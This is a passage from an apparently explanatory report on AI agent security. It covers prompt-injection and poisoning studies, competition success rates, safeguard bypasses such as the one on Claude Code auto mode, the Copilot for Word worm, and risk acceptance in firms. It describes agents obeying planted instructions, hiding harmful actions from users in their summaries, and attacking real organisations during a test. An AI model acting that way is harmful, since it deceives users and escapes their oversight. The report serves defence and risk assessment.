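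The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected to NASA's reasoning about the damage. Gas had burned a third of the way through a critical depth of rubber, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers never meant the beam to crack.

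The safe flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. If every launch had a 4% chance of disaster, NASA would still have had about a 38% chance of getting through the 24 launches before the accident without one. NASA had better evidence available in the damage to the rings, which the commission found had occurred on all four of the coldest launches but on only three of the twenty warmer ones.

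### Whether AI companies are repeating the pattern

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* that AI companies were drifting in the same way (quoted in Willison, 2025). Companies have no grounds to trust the output of their AI systems, he argued, but they let the systems take consequential actions based on it. Because this usually goes well, they gradually lower their guard or drop human oversight, and they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

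The building firm could easily do this. At first, the director wants the bookkeeper to approve every payment the agent makes. After a quiet month, he exempts payments under £100, and after a quiet summer, payments under £1,000. He has learned that nobody attacked the agent in those months, or that nobody noticed an attack, but very little about what would happen if somebody tried.

The firm is worse off than NASA in one respect. The shuttle's rubber seals failed for physical reasons, but an attacker can study how the firm relies on its agent and may leave it alone until the limit is high enough to make an attack worthwhile. The agent also changes with each new model, while the shuttle's joint stayed much the same. An update can make last year's safe record irrelevant, though it can also remove the danger.

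Vaughan's term "normalisation of deviance" fits some AI deployments poorly. NASA had a written design standard, so Vaughan could show exactly when engineers departed from it. Many firms have never written down how often an agent may fail, so they have no standard to deviate from. Such a firm may be careless, or it may have sensibly decided that the tool is worth the risk.

Rehberger's argument also inherits a weakness from Vaughan's method. She started with a disaster and worked backwards through the decisions that led to it. Engineers regularly relax standards, often because the original ones were too cautious, and the cases that end safely are rarely written about. To find out how often relaxed standards lead to disaster, researchers would have to follow a group of organisations forward from the time they first relaxed a standard. The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 does show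 that one disaster may not stop an organisation from accepting known faults. NASA had seen foam strike the shuttle on many earlier flights and had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

In January 2026, Willison's *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within the year. He wrote that he and others give these agents nearly unlimited access to their computers and feel reassured each time nothing goes wrong. He admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and that it had never happened. In August, he wrote that he would dearly like the year to prove him wrong.

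The nearest candidate came on 29 October. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that an attacker put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the marketplace of Cursor, the code editor that many programmers used in METR's first trial. The copy tried to give the attacker lasting access to users' computers. It stayed in the marketplace for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 people received it. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) adds that, according to an Anthropic employee, the company's own download channels were unaffected.

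This was a serious attack on people who use coding agents, but the attacker got in with stolen credentials and didn't need to trick an agent. Another candidate is an accident at the UK government's AI Security Institute in July, when agents being tested with their safety filters off tried to attack real people and organisations, but failed. Neither event closely matches what Willison had in mind, so on the evidence up to early November, his prediction had not come true. However, he never specified how much damage would count, so people could easily disagree about the result at the end of the year.

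### How to tell an accepted risk from deviance

Accepting a measured risk isn't deviance. By the expected-gain formula given earlier, a firm is sometimes right to leave an agent unchecked, even when it knows the agent will make mistakes. To help tell the two apart, one can ask whether the firm set its limit before the result came in and, if it changed the limit afterwards, why.

Suppose the director writes down in January that the agent may pay bills of up to £500 without approval, and that the bookkeeper will go back to approving every payment if the agent makes more than two wrong ones in a month. In March the agent makes three, and the recipients return the money. If the director restores the approvals, he is managing a risk he had accepted. If he decides that no harm was done and raises the limit to five wrong payments a month, he is repeating NASA's cycle by treating a near miss as proof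 that near misses are harmless.

He would have a good reason to raise the £500 limit if he sent the agent 300 realistic false invoices and it rejected every one. He could then be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of future frauds would succeed, provided they resemble his tests. A quiet month is much weaker evidence, because the agent may not have faced any frauds.

Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code is harder to judge. The company had evidence beyond its study of testers. Willison reports that it commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to attempt prompt injection 720 times in 72 scenarios, and that none of the attempts succeeded against the three newest Claude models. If the attempts were independent, a success rate above 0.4% is unlikely. If repeated attempts at the same scenario add almost no information, that limit rises to about 4%.

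Later in August, Rehberger reported a way around auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. It used a different kind of deception from the one in the commissioned tests, so both results can be right. Anthropic's decision looks more like a measured risk than deviance because it rested on tests that could have gone badly. But those tests covered only certain attacks, and customers will also face new ones. If Anthropic published the failure rate at which it would reverse the change, it would be easier to tell in a year whether its standard had slipped.

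### When competitors won't wait

A company can also release a product with a known fault without persuading itself that the fault is harmless. Suppose companies A and B both sell invoice agents that let some false invoices through, and each could fix the flaw by waiting six months. They are competing for £20 million of business. If they launch together, they split it equally. If one launches first, it wins £16 million and leaves £4 million for the other. Selling the flawed version costs a company £4 million in refunds and claims. With these invented figures, they would earn:

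| | B sells now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A sells now | A £6m, B £6m | A £12m, B £4m |
| A waits | A £4m, B £12m | A £10m, B £10m |

A earns £2 million more by selling now, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both sell the flawed version and earn £6 million each, although they would have earned £10 million each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both directors may fully understand the flaw and wish they had more time.

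The result depends on how much the flaw costs the seller. If it cost each company more than £6 million, each would do better to wait, whatever the other did. Suppose each flawed product does £15 million of damage, but customers bear £11 million of that and the seller only £4 million. Both companies will then launch a product they would have held back if they had to pay for all the damage.

Real companies have more options than this. They can agree on a common standard or advertise the safer product, and they may hold back if they expect to compete for years. Waiting may also achieve less than it does in the table. Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, so a company that waits for one may never sell its product.

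Direct evidence that competition makes firms skip checks is thin. In the introduction to its *State of AI Security 2026* report, the American networking and security company Cisco suggests that organisations in a hurry to use language models "may have bypassed traditional security vetting processes in favor of speed". That is plausible, but Cisco doesn't count how many did so.

### Tools that staff install themselves

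An organisation can't weigh a risk it doesn't know about. If an estimator at a building firm installs a coding agent to tidy up his spreadsheets and doesn't tell the director, the director has no chance to refuse it. The firm still takes on the risk, because the agent can read whatever the estimator can read.

The tools that staff adopt without going through procurement may be among the most dangerous. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scored 100 AI agents in ten classes on how easily an attacker could compromise each agent, how much damage it could then do, and how well its defences would limit that damage. Coding agents and agents that operate a whole computer were the most exposed and potentially the most harmful, and they had the weakest defences. Eugene Neelou, who leads the project, told Help Net Security (*Only 11% of production agents pass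 the AI agent security bar*) that such products usually bypass procurement because staff adopt them directly. This is his own observation, as the project didn't score how organisations acquire their agents.

Neelou and colleagues rated only 11% of the agents as both highly capable and well defended, and 40% as highly capable but poorly defended. Vendors often left protective controls switched off, made them optional or charged extra for them. This matters most for tools that staff install themselves, since someone who installs a tool to tidy a spreadsheet is unlikely to study its security settings. Help Net Security reports that 98% of the agents had access to private data, were exposed to untrusted content and could send information out.

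According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, the reviewers used documentation and other public evidence to score each agent in its default configuration. A vendor that claimed to filter harmful input without giving technical details could get at most one point out of three. A low score may therefore mean that a defence is weak or that the vendor has said little about it. Published attacks also worsened an agent's exposure score, so agents that researchers have studied closely can look worse than obscure ones. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge this and advise buyers to treat a clean record as a sign that nobody has looked.

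The overall AIRQ score is less useful than its components. It is calculated as

*B* × (*A* × *D*/7 + 5) / (*A* + 5)

where *A* is exposure to attack, *B* is potential damage and *D* is the strength of the defences. A higher score is supposed to be better, yet the formula multiplies everything by potential damage. An agent with an *A* of 6, a *B* of 8 and a *D* of only 3 scores 5.5, which falls in the framework's "low risk" band. A modest, well-defended agent with an *A* and a *B* of 2.5 and a *D* of 9 scores 2.7, or "critical risk". The project's creators describe the score as a measure of how much capability an organisation can afford to adopt, but a buyer who read it as a safety ranking could choose the wrong agent.

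Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026), a press release, calls the ratings independent, but Adversa AI led the project and is a security vendor, so it benefits if buyers conclude that agents arrive poorly protected. Its published method at least lets others check the calculations.

Cisco has a similar interest, and its surveys support the same conclusion. For its AI Readiness Index, Cisco (2025) surveyed 8,000 senior IT and business leaders at organisations with more than 500 employees in 30 markets. An outside firm ran the survey, and respondents didn't know that Cisco had paid for it. 83% of organisations planned to deploy agents, while 31% said they were fully equipped to control and secure them. Cisco's 2026 security report gives the second figure as 29% without explaining the difference.

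At least 52% of the organisations were planning to use agents without being fully equipped, even assuming that every fully equipped organisation was also planning to use them. They may have been planning to buy the protection too, so this doesn't mean they went on to deploy agents unprotected. "Fully equipped" is also a demanding description that a careful security chief might hesitate to accept.

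A separate Cisco survey from early 2025 bears more directly on tools that staff bring in. Of the 8,000 business leaders responsible for security who were surveyed, 60% didn't know what employees were asking generative AI tools to do. Cisco also reported that 60% of organisations lacked confidence that they could detect unapproved AI systems. These figures are nearly two years old, and companies may have improved their monitoring since. But an organisation that can't see its staff using a tool can't notice or review near misses.

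### The Epic sepsis model

Other tools come with software that an organisation already uses. Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records at many American hospitals, built a model to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals that used Epic's software could adopt the model without finding another supplier or connecting a new system to their data. By 2021, hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it, although there was little independent evidence of its accuracy.

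*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis prediction model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. If you picked one patient with sepsis and one without at random, the model would give the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Chance alone would give 50%, and Epic had reported between 76% and 83%.

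Many of the correct alerts gave doctors no new information. Only 183 of them concerned patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. At ten minutes per stay, staff would spend over six hours for each such patient. That might be worthwhile for such a deadly disease, provided staff still took the alert seriously after 37 that had led to nothing.

Epic disputed the findings, arguing that hospitals needed to tune the model before using it. In 2022, it released a revised version with a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data. The revision also relied less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which was an awkward input because a doctor who orders them usually suspects an infection already.

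Later research on the original version confirmed this problem. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) examined about 77,000 stays at the same medical centre. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time based on its scores from the whole stay. This fell to 62% based only on scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% based only on scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, when staff most needed a warning.

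The sepsis model could still help in the right setting. In a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients at a Cleveland hospital, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent the model's alerts to doctors and pharmacists for one group of patients and withheld them for the other. The typical patient received antibiotics after 2.3 hours in the first group and 3.0 hours in the second. A pharmacist who acts on an alert can speed up treatment even if the doctor already suspects sepsis. None of these studies tested the 2022 revision, so they don't show whether it solved the problem.

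Hospitals that switched the model on before 2021 had not knowingly accepted a 67% miss rate, because nobody had published one. After the rate was published, keeping the model on required no new purchase or signature, whereas turning it off required someone to make a case. Many hospitals are in this position with other models. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals in a 2023 survey said they used predictive models. Of these, 79% got models from the company that supplied their records software, and only 61% had tested their models' accuracy on their own patients.

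### A partly fixed flaw in Copilot for Word

Microsoft builds its AI assistant, Copilot, into Word. In 2026, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in one document could make Copilot change another document and copy the instructions into it, so they could spread from file to file. In his demonstration, Copilot quietly halved the figures in a financial report.

Måløy reported the flaw to Microsoft on 6 March, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. In early April, Microsoft released a new version of the editing feature that blocked his original instructions, but reworded ones still worked. On 14 July, it moved Copilot for Word to a newer AI model, and by the next day he had found a way around that too. He had planned to wait 90 days before publishing and extended this twice, according to *Context Collapse, Part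 3* (2026) on his blog, En Klype Salt. He published on 28 July, 144 days after his report, with the flaw still open and Copilot still on sale.

Microsoft didn't ignore the warning, and it may have decided that withdrawing the feature would do customers more harm than keeping it. Måløy's demonstration doesn't show that criminals have used the flaw. But the April fix shows how a company could come to believe it had fixed a fault. If Microsoft had tested only the original wording, it would have seen the attack fail and might have closed the case. Måløy's reworded attack showed that the flaw remained, which a second, harder test should also reveal.

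Customers knew less than Microsoft. For almost five months, neither Microsoft nor Måløy made the fault public, so a company that used Copilot to draft its accounts could not have decided to accept the risk. Once the fault was public, the company could stop using the feature or check its figures against the originals, but it could not repair the fault.

A finished fix may also leave some customers exposed. Måløy found two other Copilot flaws in the same year. Microsoft automatically fixed one, which affected the assistant's memory, for every customer. Its fix for the other, in Outlook, works only if an administrator has turned on a setting that marks emails from outside the organisation.

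## How integrity attacks work and how often they succeed

A language model receives its developer's rules, its user's request and any document it opens as one continuous stream of text. The surrounding software adds role tags to show where each part comes from. The model should obey text tagged as the user's, but treat text tagged as a tool's output, such as a web page or an email, only as information. The agent could have obeyed the false invoice in the building firm's inbox even if it was tagged correctly.

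### Why models mistake data for instructions

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models infer who is speaking more from how the text sounds than from its role tag. To test this, they measured which role a model assigns to a piece of text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role tags and recorded the model's internal activity, the numbers it calculates as it reads. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from this activity alone. Because the passages were identical, the probe couldn't rely on their wording.

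The researchers next tagged the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. In the four models they tested, the probe still put the average probability that the text came from the user at 76% to 88%, and the probability that it came from a tool at no more than 20%. If the models went by the tag, the user probability should have been close to zero. A message that sounded like a user's produced much the same internal activity whatever its tag.

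This confusion also predicted which attacks worked. Ye and colleagues hid the same request, to send a private file to an outside server, in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They made 1,000 attempts, varying only the text around the request. Before the agent produced any text, they used the probe to measure how strongly the request was attributed to the user, and they grouped the attempts by this measurement. The agent obeyed 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

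This correlation doesn't prove that the confusion causes the failure, but another of their experiments provides stronger evidence. Text that imitated a model's own reasoning got six models to comply with harmful requests about 60% of the time. When another model rewrote the text in a different style but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments also worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%), which suggests that an argument's plausibility had no effect on whether the models complied.

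A model can resist a planted instruction because it recognises an untrusted source, or because the instruction resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models mostly rely on the resemblance. That would fit Microsoft's first fix for Copilot, which stopped Måløy's original instructions but not his reworded ones. Relying on resemblance also means that protection interferes with legitimate requests. If the building firm's agent can't tell the bookkeeper from a stranger, making it warier of strangers' payment requests also makes it warier of hers.

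The probes covered only models with 20 billion to 120 billion weights. The largest commercial models may be better at telling their sources apart, and some of them now resist planted instructions far more often. But we can't tell from attack success rates whether these models have learned to recognise sources or were just trained on more attacks.

### Attacks that come before the agent is switched on

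Prompt injection happens while an agent is working. Poisoning training data and tampering with a component happen earlier, before the firm that will suffer the loss has anything to inspect.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training text, which would make large models hard to poison. At 0.1%, for example, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of average length to poison the same model.

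Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionately more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document contained some normal writing, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

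The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage during fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an already trained model. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the backdoor worked.

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy and does little harm. A backdoor that makes an agent pay certain invoices might require more poisoned documents, but Souly and colleagues did not test one. They also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The study shows that larger models need not be harder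 to poison, but it is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a commercial model.

Attackers can tamper with a component without fooling a language model. On 24 March 2026, Willison cited an attack that morning on LiteLLM, a software library that lets programs send requests to many companies' language models. He used it to illustrate the danger to projects that don't fix the exact version of each library they install, and so may install a tampered update automatically. Anthropic had introduced auto mode for Claude Code the same day. By default, auto mode let the agent install libraries that a project already listed, so Willison warned that it would not protect users from this kind of attack.

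An attacker can also use prompt injection to gain access to a component. The developers of Cline, a coding agent, used an AI system to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions planted in a report could eventually expose the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. According to Willison, the developers didn't act promptly on Khan's warning, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered version, which only installed another AI agent, OpenClaw. The attacker could have installed something far more harmful.

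Planted instructions fail if the agent ignores them, whereas a tampered library usually runs on the computer of anyone who installs it. The success of a component attack therefore depends mostly on whether a firm receives the bad version and how soon somebody notices.

### Adding attacks to the expected gain

To include attacks in the expected-gain formula, subtract one more term from the gain per task, *G*:

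*G* − *qsA*

Here *q* is the share of tasks that someone attacks, and *A* is the loss the attacker chooses. The attack success rate, *s*, is the share of attacks that work and also get past any check.

In the earlier example, the firm gained £5 per task when the bookkeeper checked the agent's work. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed and each success costs the firm £100,000. An attacked task then costs £1,000 on average, so the whole gain disappears if someone attacks 0.5% of the firm's tasks, or one in 200. With other success rates and losses, the gain disappears at these shares:

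| Attack success rate | Loss of £1,000 | Loss of £10,000 | Loss of £100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% of tasks | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | Never | 50% | 5% |

The firm can't work out any of these numbers from the agent's ordinary error rate. Suppose it tests the agent on 10,000 old invoices and finds ten mistakes. It can expect about one mistake in 1,000 similar invoices, but if none of the old invoices was an attack, it has learned nothing about *s*. It can't estimate *A* from the size of past mistakes either. The agent might misread a timber bill by £360, but a thief would ask for the largest sum he thought would go through.

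The share of tasks under attack also depends on how profitable attacks are. Suppose a false invoice costs 10p to email and brings in £9,500 if the agent pays it. At a success rate of 1%, each email brings in £95 on average. If a better model cuts the rate to 0.01%, each email still brings in 95p on average. The firm loses 99% less per attack, but the attack remains profitable and the thief could send more emails. Thieves also have to open bank accounts and avoid arrest, which may deter them even when the price of an email doesn't.

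Repetition favours the attacker because one success is enough. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of a hundred works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The same average success rate can also describe two different situations, as the same average error rate did for the two invoice readers. If the agent obeys any given email 1% of the time at random, the thief can resend the same email until it works. If the agent always obeys 1% of possible wordings and never obeys the rest, resending a failed email is useless, but the thief only has to find one wording that works. That wording will then work every time against this firm, and probably often against others with the same agent.

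The firm has more control over *A* than over what thieves try. If its agent can't pay more than £500, a 1% success rate costs the firm at most £5 on average per attacked task, and these losses would cancel out its gains from using the agent only if every task were an attack. This assumes that thieves can't get around the limit by splitting a large bill into smaller ones.

### What happens when attackers adapt

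A developer can test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker may study the defence first and keep changing his method until something works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences as such an attacker would. Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some defences aimed to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a model.

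For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. Their automated methods generated candidate attacks, scored the results, kept the most promising and produced variations on them. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. The original evaluations of most of the 12 defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

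Two of the defences were meant to make the user's request stand out from the material around it. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist known attacks, the success rate was 2% for fixed attacks and 96% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks also got past three of the four separate filters for malicious text more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.

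Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker. A defence called MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions as before. An automated search got past MELON 76% of the time with no information about the defence, and 95% of the time with full information.

Automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while each case was beaten by at least one human competitor.

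Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be beaten, not how often real attackers would beat them. They gave their attacks plenty of computing power and gave some of them detailed feedback that a real target would probably not provide. They also concede that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may be the only kind many firms face.

Two public competitions give a better idea of how often individual attempts work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by trying to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and over 62,000 succeeded. Every model committed every type of violation at least once.

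Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. A session can include many attempts, so these figures are higher than the success rate per attempt, which was about 3.4%.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. After one attack per violation, models had committed between 20% and 60% of the violations. After ten, most models had committed close to 100%. An attacker who starts with proven attacks can therefore succeed much more often than the 3.4% average, which includes every failed attempt.

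### Attacks that leave no trace

A later Gray Swan competition counted only attacks that the user would probably not notice. The planted text had to make the agent do something harmful and give a final answer that didn't reveal it. In one case, it had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent messages. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

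Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Competitors still successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, which suggests that competitors were not exhausting a small set of weaknesses.

The headline rates understate how often agents obeyed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and left it out of its answer in about 53% of those. Opus 4.5 left it out in about 24% of the attempts where it took the action, which, given its headline rate, implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of all attempts. The building firm would lose its money whether or not the agent hid the action, although it might get some back if it noticed quickly.

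Dziemian and colleagues also reran a selection of successful attacks. Those that had worked on a Claude or GPT model generally worked on the same model again at least half the time. An attacker may need hundreds of attempts to find an attack that works on a strong model, but he can then reuse it and generally succeed far more often than 0.5% of the time. If half of his attacks succeeded and each success cost the building firm £100,000, attacking one task in 10,000 would cancel out the firm's gain.

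An attacker could also reuse the same attack on other models and in other scenarios. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with minor changes, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Firms that use different models may therefore still suffer losses from the same attack in the same week.

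Competitors could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Thieves usually lack these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that have only one turn to work. Most of the models also ran without the step-by-step reasoning that many customers use, which may have made them easier to fool. But the rates are averages over competitors of very different skill, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do better.

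*Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) finds that an attack tends to leave no trace in the agent's answer if the agent returns to the user's task after following the planted instruction. The researchers could cause this deliberately in tests on four models. They studied only single requests, and a user might notice something wrong later in a longer conversation.

A check may catch most of an agent's ordinary mistakes but almost none of these attacks. If the bookkeeper reads only the agent's summary, she will see that it paid the timber merchant as she asked, but she would have to look at the bank statement to find the other payment.

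### Whether newer models are harder to attack

Developers publish some attack success rates in system cards, which report how they tested a new model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred.

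If the attempts had been independent, these rates would have been about 38% and 99%. The difference suggests that some targets failed quickly while others resisted almost every attempt. Assuming independence can therefore exaggerate how much persistence helps an attacker who wants one particular firm's money. The error matters less for an attacker who will take money from any firm, because he can move on to an easier target.

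Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes more recent results from the system card for Claude Opus 5. They show how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
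| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The success rate of attacks on Anthropic's models fell by more than half between Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and Opus 5, released in July. The rate for a single attempt fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. OpenAI's rate barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits the results of both competitions, which showed at most a weak link between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. Resistance seems to depend more on how a developer trains its models.

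Even a 2% success rate could support a criminal business. If the benchmark reflected real conditions, a thief who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 firms could expect to succeed at about 20 of them.

However, attack success rates vary with the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported that a single attempt in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards. Both rates are more than four times the same model's 0.5% on the benchmark above.

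Different tests can reverse the ranking of models. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol resisted attacks better than the other GPT-5.6 models. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests of attacks hidden in outside material, 3.77% succeeded against Sol, compared with 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks on Sol, generated by an automated attacker, succeeded only about 0.05% of the time, so a firm that read only that figure would greatly underestimate the risk from attacks hidden in its email.

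Developers can also train their models on attacks like those in the tests. After the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating AI company the attacks on its own models to help it strengthen those models. This is sensible and probably explains some of the progress. But if Ye and colleagues are right that models mainly learn to recognise familiar attacks, scores on similar tests will improve faster than resistance to new attacks.

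### What a run of failed attacks can prove

In the best results for the newest models, no attacks succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, although OpenAI had said in December that prompt injection might never be fully solved. All 720 attempts also failed in the Trajectory Labs test of auto mode, described earlier. Anthropic had not seen that test's 72 scenarios in advance, so it could not have prepared its models for them specifically.

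The two limits given earlier for this test, 0.4% and 4%, assume that each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s*, so the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. That chance is about 5% when *s* is 0.4% and *n* is 720, or when *s* is 4% and *n* is 72. The smaller *n* counts the ten attempts in each scenario as one.

Anthropic's wording also leaves unclear whether there were 720 attempts on each of the three models or 720 in total. If the total was 720, split equally, each model had 240 attempts, and the limit for any one model would be about 1.2% even if the attempts were independent.

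These differences matter when a loss is large. If a successful attack cost the building firm £100,000, attackers who succeeded 0.4% of the time would wipe out its £5 gain by targeting about 1.2% of its tasks. At a 4% success rate, they would need to target only about 0.12%.

The calculation assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test, so neither limit applies to an adaptive attacker, who looks for ones that don't. Nasr and colleagues found that defences that let through 1% or 2% of fixed attacks let through more than 95% of adaptive ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

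Attacks also failed in a public challenge where people could change their approach as they went. Fernando Irarrázaval invited anyone to email his AI assistant, which ran on Opus 4.6, and trick it into revealing a secret. Willison reports that about 2,000 people sent about 6,000 emails, none of which succeeded. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate above 0.05% would be unlikely. Willison took the result as a sign that developers' efforts to train their models against prompt injection were working, but he still advised against using an agent where an attack could do irreversible damage.

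Irarrázaval's assistant had an easier job than the building firm's agent. He had told it never to reveal the secret in response to an email, so it could refuse every such request without inconveniencing anyone. The firm's agent has to pay most of the invoices that arrive by email, and a false one may look much like the rest. Attackers' first attempts against Opus 4.6 also succeeded 17.8% of the time when it used a graphical interface, so its record with one inbox doesn't carry over to other work.

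Google suspended an account involved in the challenge because so many emails were arriving. An attacker who needs thousands of attempts against one target may attract attention long before succeeding, but can avoid making those attempts on the target by first developing a working attack on their own copy of the agent.

Rehberger bypassed auto mode, a safeguard in Claude Code, by getting the agent to run ordinary-looking code in a setting where he had planted a malicious file. He said this worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, the agent noticed the problem and tried to shut the malicious program down, but auto mode, which had allowed the program to start, blocked the command.

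A commenter on the programming forum Lobsters objected that this wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because the agent never followed instructions planted on the attacker's website. Willison agreed and described it as a "confused environment attack", in which the agent does what its user wants but its environment makes the action harmful.

Under either name, it is an integrity attack, since Rehberger tampered with material the agent used and made it take a harmful action, and a customer would lose the same files or money. At a success rate of 80% and a loss of £100,000, the building firm's gain would disappear if one task in 16,000 exposed its agent to such an attack. To estimate *s* for its own agent, the firm would have to include every kind of tampering that could reach it, and a prompt injection test covers only one.

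## What integrity attacks have changed in deployment

Suppose the building firm's director reads that an agent at another company paid a false invoice. He could get rid of his own agent, or wait for a safer version before giving it more work. He could restrict which accounts it can pay, or have the bookkeeper approve every payment. Or he could carry on and treat an occasional theft as a business expense. Companies and governments have responded in all these ways since late 2025. Even the strictest have usually banned one product or type of product from work computers, rather than all agents.

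### Refusing to use an agent

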